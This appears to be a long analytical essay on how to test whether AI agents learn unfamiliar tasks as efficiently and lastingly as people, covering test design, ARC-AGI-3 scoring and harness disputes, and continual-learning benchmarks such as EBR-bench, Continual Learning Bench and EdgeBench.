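The tasks must be new to the agent and to its developers. Ideally, people with no connection to the developers would invent the tasks after training had ended and keep them secret until the test. They would have to replace the tasks afterwards, because developers might learn them from records of the agent's attempts. They would also need to draw the tasks at random from a stated range, or Shieber's reasoning from a sample to a general ability would not apply.

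Ordinary people should take the same test as the agent, with the same instructions, information and tools. If people see a picture while the agent gets a list of numbers, a difference in scores may reflect only the format. Both should get the same amount of practice, counted in attempts or actions rather than hours. Their experience before the test can't be equal, because an adult has spent decades handling objects, while a language model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Unfamiliar tasks reduce the effect of this difference but don't remove it. Chollet's formula corrects for prior knowledge, but it can't be computed exactly.

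The tasks should be about as varied as one person can manage, including some that involve objects and some that involve other people. After a few weeks, the testers should check what each learner has retained, then set a related task to see whether the earlier practice helps. For comparison, they also need to give the related task to people and fresh copies of the agent that have never practiced the original one.

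Nobody should help the agent during the test. Block describes a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, but who is only passing each one's moves to the other. An engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions between tasks is also helping, though less obviously. The testers should also report how much money and computing the agent used. An agent that needs a lot of both can still be adaptable, but if the amounts doubled with every extra rule in a game, its method would soon become intractable.

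### A small test with invented numbers

A panel could apply these conditions as follows. All the numbers are invented. The panel makes up thirty tasks, such as a card game with a hidden scoring rule and a parcel-sorting machine with unlabeled levers, and a related task for each that shares some of its rules. Forty adults and four agents get eight attempts at each original task. A month later, with no practice in between, they try each original task once more and then try its related task once. A separate group of adults and fresh copies of the agents try only the related tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the median for people.

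| Learner | Attempt 1 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 8 | A month later | Related task, with earlier practice | Related task, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 55 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 22 |
| Expert | 72 | 73 | 73 | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| Slow | 10 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Forgetful | 21 | 58 | 74 | 21 | 22 | 22 |
| Steady | 18 | 54 | 69 | 61 | 38 | 20 |

A learning curve plots the score against the number of attempts. The curve for people rises quickly and then starts to level off. Expert does better than people on every attempt, but its curve is almost flat, so it learned very little during the test. Its training may have included similar tasks, or its general knowledge may have been enough to do well. The panel would need less familiar tasks to find out.

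Slow's curve is also almost flat, but near the bottom. If it reached 95 after 5,000 attempts, a test that measured only final skill would rank it first. Forgetful learns slightly faster than people, so it would pass a test that ended on the first day. A month later it is back where it started, and practice has not helped it with the related task.

Steady's results are close to those of people. People gained 50 points over eight attempts and still had 40 of them, or 80%, a month later. Steady gained 51 points and kept 43, or 84%. Earlier practice raised both scores on the related task by 18 points.

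Even these results wouldn't be enough for a pass, because an average can hide large gaps. Steady's average of 69 on the eighth attempt could come from scores of about 86 on twenty-four tasks and zero on six that require hands. The panel should report every task separately and expect an agent to do well on about as many tasks as a typical participant does.

Thirty tasks are also too few. Suppose Steady matched the typical participant on more than three-quarters of them. By Shieber's formula, an agent that could match the typical participant on fewer than half of all such tasks would still have up to a 15% chance of scoring that well. With 100 tasks, the chance would be at most 0.2%.

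### What a pass would show about experience

The test measures what an agent can learn and do, but some researchers think a certain kind of learning is also a sign of experience. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose that "unlimited associative learning" marks the point in evolution by which animals had become conscious, in the minimal sense of having any experiences. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of color and smell means food, even if neither does on its own. It can also connect events separated in time, build one association on another, and revise how much it values something.

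Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that unlimited associative learning requires an animal to combine features into a single object, attend to some things over others, keep recent events in mind, and rate what happens as good or bad. Researchers often include these abilities in their accounts of consciousness, even when they disagree about much else. Ginsburg and Jablonka infer that the abilities evolved together, so unlimited associative learning indicates that an animal has the others too. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has worked with them on using the idea to investigate which animals are conscious.

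Steady might well show this kind of learning, but a reliable sign of feeling in animals may not be reliable in machines. We expect these abilities to occur together because they evolved together, but engineers can build some without the others. For instance, a short reinforcement-learning program can build one association on another, yet few people think it feels anything.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch raises another problem, which he calls the gaming problem. A language model can reproduce the behavior that people treat as a sign of feeling because its training data contain so many examples. This worry is greatest for conversation about pain or pleasure and weaker for learning an unfamiliar game, since an agent cannot win just by imitating descriptions of people learning. But developers who knew that a kind of learning counted as a sign of consciousness could design an agent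 to show it.

Someone who thinks experience depends only on how a system processes information could reply that a machine organized like an animal's brain should count as conscious too. Testers would then have to examine how the machine works, because similar scores don't show that it is organized the same way. Failing the test wouldn't show that an agent lacked experience either. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides would probably do badly when they returned to the test a month later, but they can still feel pain.

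## Evidence on learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience

Researchers often use games to compare how fast people and machines learn, because a computer can count every move and score both players in the same way. In 2015 DeepMind reported that a neural network called DQN had learned to play 49 Atari 2600 games, many of them about as well as a professional games tester. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) examined how much practice this took. The tester had practiced each game for about two hours, and the network for about 924. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, an improved version of the network still played little better than at random after two hours.

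Later programs closed this gap in practice time. In 2021 EfficientZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, practiced 26 Atari games for about two hours each and beat the human score in the median game. But it learned each game from scratch, without using what it had learned in the others.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a single network that practiced a vast number of small tasks in a simulated 3D world. In a typical task, the agent had to make a certain object by bringing two others together, without knowing which two would work. It got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones, and the training rewarded its total score over all the attempts. An automatic curriculum chose tasks at the edge of its ability. This training taught the agent to explore, for example by trying a pair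 of objects and using the result on its next attempt.

The developers then stopped updating the agent's weights and gave it new tasks, including thirty hand-designed ones that people also tried. Both the people and the agent improved over a few attempts, and the agent often found a solution within minutes. It learned in context at roughly human speed, but only after billions of practice steps in the same world, with the same kinds of objects and hidden rules. The experiment therefore didn't test how well it would do in a different kind of world.

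### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of an agent

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released a test with 135 small video games, each meant to be unlike the others or any existing game. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

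The instructions list the available actions and tell the agent that it is playing a game and should try to win. They don't explain what the keys do, which part of the picture the agent controls, or what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, which the agent has to discover by moving around and seeing what happens.

The designers wanted the games to depend on as little outside knowledge as possible. A player needs to expect that objects persist and collide, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, and green never means "go". Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy introduction, and later levels require players to combine what they have learned. To make sure that luck wasn't enough, the designers ran a million steps of random play and required that no level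 after the first be completed this way.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55, the Semi-Private set, for testing commercial models, and reserves the last 55 for a prize competition.

### The human testers

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. It gave them one attempt at each game and prompted them to stop after 20 minutes. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

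ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least one person finished each game, though many people failed at individual games. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, all ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the fourteen who tried bp35 did. Across all 25 games, about 42% of attempts (145 of 342) ended with a finished game. A forum user, momom2, complains that ARC Prize chose its measures to guarantee high human scores. That is too harsh, since the rule for keeping a game is public, but it's true that 100% is well above what one ordinary person would score. A low score therefore makes a model look further behind a typical person than it is, and a score near 100% is more impressive than the word "baseline" suggests.

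People and models got the same instructions, but people saw the grid as a colored picture, while models received it as text. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the format wasn't what held models back, because one model that scored 0% on a game nearly mastered it in the same format once researchers supplied a good strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning on this test. If so, the early scores partly reflected models' difficulty reading grids as text, which people didn't have to do.

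### How the scoring works

Action efficiency is how few actions an agent needs to solve a new environment, compared with people meeting it for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle one as the baseline, *h*. If the agent completes the level in *a* actions, its score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

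(The printed formula squares the cap too, which would allow 132%, but the text says 115%.)

Suppose five people complete a level in 18, 24, 30, 41 and 95 actions, so that the baseline is 30. An agent that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)², or about 56%. An agent that takes 60 actions scores 25% rather than 50%, because the ratio is squared. An agent that takes 24 actions would score 156%, but scores are capped at 115%. In the official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline, which is 150 actions here.

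Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. If this is the fourth level, the agent that took 40 actions earns 0.56 × 4/21, or about 11 of the game's 100 points. An agent that completes only the first four levels can get at most 10/21 of the points, or about 48%, however few actions it uses. The final score is the average over all the games.

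As a result, an agent that completed every level but always needed 26% more actions than the baseline would score only 63%.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level counts as an action. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can write thousands of words before it presses a key. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game an agent needs, not how much computing it does or what it knew beforehand.

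### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the Semi-Private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and in July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for Anthropic's new model.

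In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better. ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses, each at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with the cost of each run.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
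| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each test once and doesn't average several runs, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% may be due to chance. The policy also sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which every run in the table exceeds. The best Standard run cost about $475 per game and the best Provider Adapter run about $340. A human tester cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

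ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. These figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, which used the Provider Adapter harness at the maximum setting. ARC Prize gives no such figures for the Standard harness, and it doesn't state whether the levels come from the Semi-Private games, the public ones or both. The human median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the result stronger than if it also included those who got stuck.

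ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now says advanced models show a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that has worked out the rules usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra kept track of the rules in its own shorthand. In one game with moving parts, its notes included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of mechanisms it identified by color number.

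The best recorded score is already 99.9%, so later models have almost no room to improve on it, though they can still finish the games more cheaply or do better with the Standard harness.

### What each harness keeps

Both harnesses show the model the grid and pass its action to the game, but they differ in what they keep from one action to the next. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, which the testers can't read. When the record gets too long, this harness condenses it using the company's own method, known as compaction.

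OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why harness settings affect scores so much. In July the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so about forty grids would reach that limit.

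When OpenAI ran the public games with reasoning retained and compaction turned on, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. ARC Prize also found that Astra used less text with the Provider Adapter, about half as much overall in the games it finished with both harnesses.

### Whether the harness is part of the agent

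ARC Prize originally refused to count harnesses in its official scores, mainly because people can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then measures the engineers' intelligence along with the model's. Researchers at Duke University, for example, built a harness after working with three of the public games. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also argues that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need outside help with a new task, just as its human testers had no tools.

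OpenAI argues that nobody uses a model alone. It already used retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, and it trains its models to work with them. The comparison with people also supports OpenAI on this point. The testers had no notepad, but they could remember why they had made their last move. If a tester forgot all her reasoning every time she pressed a key and had only a few scribbled notes, we wouldn't consider her score a fair measure of how fast she learns.

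According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet has since ruled out harnesses that are built for the test or contain knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

This seems the right rule for judging an artificial agent, because it depends on who does the learning. The Provider Adapter harness contains nothing about any particular game, so anything Astra knew about a game's rules by the end came from playing it or from its training. The agent therefore deserves credit for the 99.9%, if "agent" means the model together with its memory software. It would deserve less if it had also been given a strategy that its engineers had worked out from similar games.

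Opus 5's 30.16% and Astra's 62.7% are the right scores for comparing the models because both come from ARC Prize's minimal official setup. Comparing Opus 5's 30.16% with Astra's 99.9% exaggerates the difference, since Astra got that score with other settings, and Opus 5 might also do much better with other settings.

ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For the maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. The human testers had no comparable tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

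### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers outside ARC Prize have also reported near-perfect scores. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness. Bedi (2026) reports in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* that an agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100. A second agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 after learning from manuals the first had written.

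These scores are much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own tests. Outside researchers generally have to use the public games, as *Schema* (2026), a paper about another harness, notes of its own experiments. An agent's developers and the companies that train the models can study those games beforehand. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Bedi cites an official scorecard for the perfect run, but a scorecard shows only what happened in the games, not whether the agent or its developers had seen them before.

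The Gemini agent used a manual, just as the board-game player used her printed rulebook. Using a manual tests how well an agent applies what someone else has discovered, whereas the games were designed to test whether it can make discoveries itself.

ARC Prize compares scores on the public and Semi-Private games to check for overfitting. A model has overfitted if it has learned the particular test instead of the ability behind it. But ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder: the launch paper calls the private games significantly more difficult, while the testing policy says the public games are harder than the Semi-Private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones with the official harness, which fits the paper better. Until ARC Prize settles this, a gap between scores on the two sets is hard to interpret.

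### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra generally intelligent

By the standard in the launch paper, a system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human action efficiency, on average, on private games it sees for the first time. Astra met this standard on the Semi-Private games with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

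ARC Prize had said at launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, so this standard wasn't introduced after the results. Its reasons are good. The games all have the same narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite goal. A person learning a new job has to cope with unreliable equipment, colleagues who change their minds, and goals that nobody has stated clearly. The games don't test any of this, or what the agent still knows a month later.

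Even so, the result counts against some objections to adaptable machines. Roli and colleagues argued that a robot without the relevant facts could discover a new use for an object only by luck. In these games nobody gives the agent the relevant facts, and luck almost never gets a player past the first level, yet Astra usually needed fewer actions than people did. Roli and colleagues could correctly reply that the designers fixed every object and rule in advance, so the agent was searching a closed set of possibilities, which makes the games much simpler than a kitchen. But the agent still picked out what mattered in an unfamiliar scene, and that is at least part of what they thought an algorithm couldn't do.

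### Whether practice on similar games explains the scores

Once a test is public, a company can train a model on games like the ones in it. Engineers could generate thousands of grid games with hidden rules and reward the model for exploring and planning well as it plays. The model might learn to try each key once, to look for the part of the picture that moves, and to expect the first level to introduce the controls. Those habits would help on private games the model had never seen.

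ARC Prize believes that something similar happened with its two earlier tests, in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's own number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

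According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and hasn't explained the jump in its score. Guanghan Ning ran the model on Witness, his private collection of interactive puzzle games, where it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type.

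Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated lapse. He added that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness too, though they were much smaller. So practice on similar games may explain part of Opus 5's rise, but probably not all of it. None of this evidence is about Astra.

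Astra needed only half as many actions as people, but this doesn't settle the matter either. It may have done more reasoning between moves, or it may have started with more knowledge of how such games work. In the second case, Chollet's formula would give it a lower score for learning ability. But some prior practice is fair, since many of the human testers had presumably played video games for years. If practice on thousands of games has produced an agent that can quickly learn almost any new game, that agent is adaptable within games. The remaining question is how far its adaptability extends beyond them.

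The most direct test would be for OpenAI to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training includes games like these, and for ARC Prize to evaluate both on the private set. Practice on such games would explain very little of the result if the copy trained without them scored nearly as well, and most of it if that copy's score fell to a few percent.

Outsiders could run a different experiment without OpenAI's help. It would meet the earlier conditions for a sound test but use new tasks without grids, keys or levels, such as a trading game with hidden rules or an invented language with an unfamiliar grammar. If the model still learned as efficiently as people, its ability would extend well beyond the kind of game it might have practiced. If it did much worse than people, its ARC-AGI-3 score would be a poor guide to how well it adapts in general.

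## Evidence on lasting learning and the physical world

A model that learned every unfamiliar game as fast as a person but had to relearn them all the next day would still lack part of human adaptability. People keep what they learn, and much of it involves their hands. In mid-2026, leading AI systems did badly on tests of lasting learning and manual skill. By November they were doing much better, though not on everything.

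### Fixed weights and limited context

A language model can learn a new game through in-context learning while its weights stay fixed. It keeps what it learns in its context, the record of the current session, which includes the instructions, the results of past actions and some of the model's own reasoning.

The context can hold only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). If it holds 250,000 tokens and one game uses 100,000, the harness has to delete or summarize details of the first game during the third. After a hundred games, the model's weights are unchanged, and the model has gained only what the harness kept.

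Written notes partly make up for this. When the company Vals AI had GPT-6 Astra play the video game Minecraft for 141 hours, the model wrote itself reminders, including, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes*, "GREEN tall thing ahead was SUGARCANE, NOT creeper!" (A creeper is a monster that explodes.) An agent can also save programs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon that wrote 2,783 short programs and kept 42 functions for reuse. After a fireball destroyed items they had dropped, they worked out the cause and wrote rules to prevent a repeat. They died 605 times before killing the dragon at the end of the game.

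An agent that keeps notes has to recognize what is worth writing down, find it again when it matters, and correct it when it turns out to be wrong. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Someone who has written down "lean into the turn" may still be unable to ride a bicycle. Notes don't guarantee steady progress either. Astra did little except farm potatoes for several hours after an explosion destroyed its best equipment.

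One advantage of notes over human memory is that they don't fade. After a month without practice, the board-game player would forget some of what she knew, but an agent would lose nothing if its harness kept the file. A month of other work would be harder for the agent, because it would then have thousands of notes to search and keep consistent.

### How new training can erase old skills

A skill stored in the weights takes up no context and doesn't have to be put into words. But updating the weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, even in a tiny model. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by a weight *a* and its second by a weight *b*, then adds the results.

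In task A, the inputs are 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. Training has set both weights to 1, so the model gets it right. In task B, the inputs are 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Because the second input is 0, *b* has no effect on the answer, and training on task B changes only *a*, which rises to 3. The model now solves task B, but its answer to task A has become 4, an error that did not show up during training on task B.

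The model could have learned both skills, since weights of 3 and −1 solve both tasks. Alternating between the tasks during training would have produced those weights. Developers can do the same with large networks by mixing old examples into new training, but then they have to keep the old examples and use computation to train on them again. They can also give each task its own weights, which protects old skills but makes it harder to apply what the network learned from one task to another.

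The more easily a system changes, the faster it learns but the more it forgets. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity. People face the same trade-off and still add skills for decades without losing most of the old ones, so it doesn't rule out lasting learning in principle.

An agent can lose old abilities even if its weights never change. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, stored skills and specialist helper agents to a harness in stages, and tests whether an agent can still do what it did before. Some leading agents got worse, and the lowest score for retaining earlier abilities was −34.7%. A longer list of options presumably gives an agent more ways to choose wrongly, which is a mild form of the frame problem.

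### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, built EBR-bench to test whether models improve with practice. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game consists mostly of cards and text, so difficulty interpreting images is not much of a handicap. The test covers the opening segment, which has 21 objectives and takes a person two to four hours. Mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

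The first results appeared in July in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026). Each model played the game 10 or 30 times with the rulebook, a card database and a map. It was told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count and was encouraged to take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat better than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

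Most of the tactical mistakes involved fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and got about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got 7.7 rounds, and random play took 3.5 and got 5.3. These figures are consistent with a 24-card deck that loses one card each round in addition to the fatigue. For the expert, 24 / (1 + 0.6) = 15. An agent that had learned just one thing, to deal with threats before chasing objectives, would have had much more time to score.

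The models also experimented very little. Players build their own decks, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 broad types of deck, but every model used one type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another.

### The strategy guide

To test whether poor note-taking was the problem, Epoch AI gave the models a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The July report called this a modest improvement, given that the guide was almost an answer key.

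Epoch AI later reported in a correction that it had replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow, and that this version raised scores by more. This changes the diagnosis somewhat. If the models could use exact instructions well but general advice much less well, part of their difficulty was in working out what to do, not in carrying it out. However, following exact instructions is not the kind of learning the test was meant to measure.

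The harness also affected scores. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the harness condensed its context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the maximum. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the earlier condensing. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. It suggested making agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it wanted to know whether models would do this on their own. That seems right for a test of adaptability, since nobody makes human players reorganize their memories.

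Epoch AI also changed how it measures learning. It now compares a model's best score in the last two of ten playthroughs with its best score in a separate run of only two, where the model has to do its best from the start. In July the differences were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. The title of the July report is therefore out of date, although a gain of five in one setting is not yet strong evidence of steady improvement. Epoch AI has dropped the 18-playthrough runs, which added little.

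### A perfect score from one card

GPT-6 Astra's results rose sharply in September. It got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to the October update summarized on Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, one of the researchers behind the test. The card lets a player bypass much of the planning about fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used it without fully exploiting it. Epoch AI banned the card after Astra's results.

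Epoch AI's description of the test doesn't make clear how Astra arrived at this strategy. Astra had a tool for looking up cards, so it might have seen the possibility as soon as it read the text. That would be good reasoning about written rules, and practice would have added little to it. Or it might have tried the card, noted that it worked well, and built a strategy around it over several playthroughs. That would be adaptation in the full sense, because the competence would have come from experience. Testers could distinguish the two by allowing the card and comparing Astra's two-playthrough runs with its ten-playthrough runs. If perfect scores were equally common in both, Astra didn't need the practice.

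The trick is no reason to dismiss the result, since it was within the rules and the best of Epoch AI's human participants also used it. Noticing that one overlooked thing solves most of the problem is close to what Roli and colleagues described when they wrote about affordances. But a player who depends on one card may know little about the rest of the game, so banning the card helped show what else Astra could do.

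Since Astra's release, leading models have averaged above the median human participant and occasionally matched the best. For the human comparison, Epoch AI recruited only fifteen people, through its researchers' own contacts, and two dropped out. Participants had varying experience of the game. They used the same text-based version as the models and could play up to ten times.

### Measuring what experience adds

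A high score may come from ability that a model had before it started. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, try to remove this effect by running every system twice. In one run it keeps its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it starts each problem afresh. Their measure is

gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ the average without it, and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest average possible. If a system averages 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15/60, or 25%.

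The test has six tasks, each a series of problems that share something the agent can discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure labels and inconsistent formats (some prices are in cents, others in dollars). It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false. In another, an agent examines 90 radio scans to map which frequencies are in use. Transmitters fall silent for long periods, but an agent that remembers a silent one can still include it on the map.

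Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with its whole history in context. Its gain fell to 18.2% when it relied on a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad. More elaborate memory software usually did no better, although one system, Mem0, matched the gain GPT-5.4 made with its full history. The models learned most about sales forecasting and the radio scans, and almost nothing about poker, a programming project or disease outbreaks. They often stuck to an early mistake even after feedback showed it was wrong.

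Asawa and colleagues also looked at what happened when a task's conditions changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad carried over the most from one set of conditions to the next but was slower to learn the new ones. GPT-5.4 with its full history carried over almost nothing, so its gains came from repeated practice under the same conditions. This resembles the trade-off between stability and plasticity, even though no weights changed.

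Keeping the whole history works only while it fits in the context, and most of these series have at most a few dozen problems. The models date from early 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what later models can do.

Other tests control the order of tasks more tightly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes AgentCL, in which Shu and colleagues arrange coding, research and language-reasoning tasks in controlled sequences to evaluate memory and whether an agent can combine what it learned in separate tasks. The order matters because scores will rise without learning if the later tasks are easier. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 ladders of five related work assignments, and its definition of learning covers both updated weights and saved files. That fits the definition of adaptability, which doesn't depend on where an agent stores what it knows.

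### Twelve hours on one task

ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. It has 134 tasks in areas such as science, software, mathematics and games, on which human experts spent an average of 57 hours each. An agent works on one task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work, submit it to a hidden judge, and use the feedback to improve it.

Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows the curve

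*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹/*t*)^β),

where *t* is the time spent, *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time needed to get halfway to it, and β sets how steep the rise is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and β equal to 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four and 48 after eight.

The proposed explanation is that each solved part of a task helps with the parts next to it. If *x* is the share of the possible score already earned, progress per unit of log *t* is βx(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because few parts have been solved to build on, and it slows again near the end because little is left to find. The curve describes averages well, but progress on a single task often has long plateaus and sudden jumps.

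The claim that learning speed doubles about every three months comes from 18 of the tasks, on which different models' first attempts scored about the same. *EdgeBench* defines learning speed as the improvement over the two hours after the first attempt. Learning speed grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The trend compares successive models, so it doesn't show that any one model learned faster as it gained experience. It also can't continue for long, because the scale ends at 100. Models that make similar first attempts may still differ in what they know, because a newer model may know a useful technique that it tries only after something else fails.

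The best score so far can also rise through luck, without any learning, because it keeps the highest result of repeated attempts. The best of six dice rolls, for example, averages about 5.6, compared with 3.5 for a single roll. *EdgeBench* therefore compares one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the separate runs averaged 36.1, so luck doesn't explain all of the improvement.

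Still, the difference of 6.9 points may not be entirely due to learning, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its knowledge. An agent that resumes half-finished work can finish sooner than one that starts over, even if neither has learned anything. The testers could separate the effects of learning and saved work by letting an agent keep its notes but deleting its work, or by giving it a related task afterwards.

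### Why the tests give different answers

The same scores can look like learning on one test and not on another. Suppose an agent plays ten games and scores 8, 9, 6, 11, 7, 8, 10, 7, 9 and 8. Its best score so far rises from 8 to 11, which looks like learning. But its best score in the last two games is 9. If its best score in a separate run of two games is also 9, Epoch AI's method would find no learning.

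| Test | What the agent keeps | What counts as learning | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBR-bench | Notes and summaries of earlier play | Better final scores than in a run with almost no practice | Other games |
| Continual Learning Bench | Its full history, notes or another form of memory | Better results with experience than without | Changes to the weights |
| EdgeBench | Its history and all its unfinished work | A rise in the best score so far | Whether it can use the learning on a later task |

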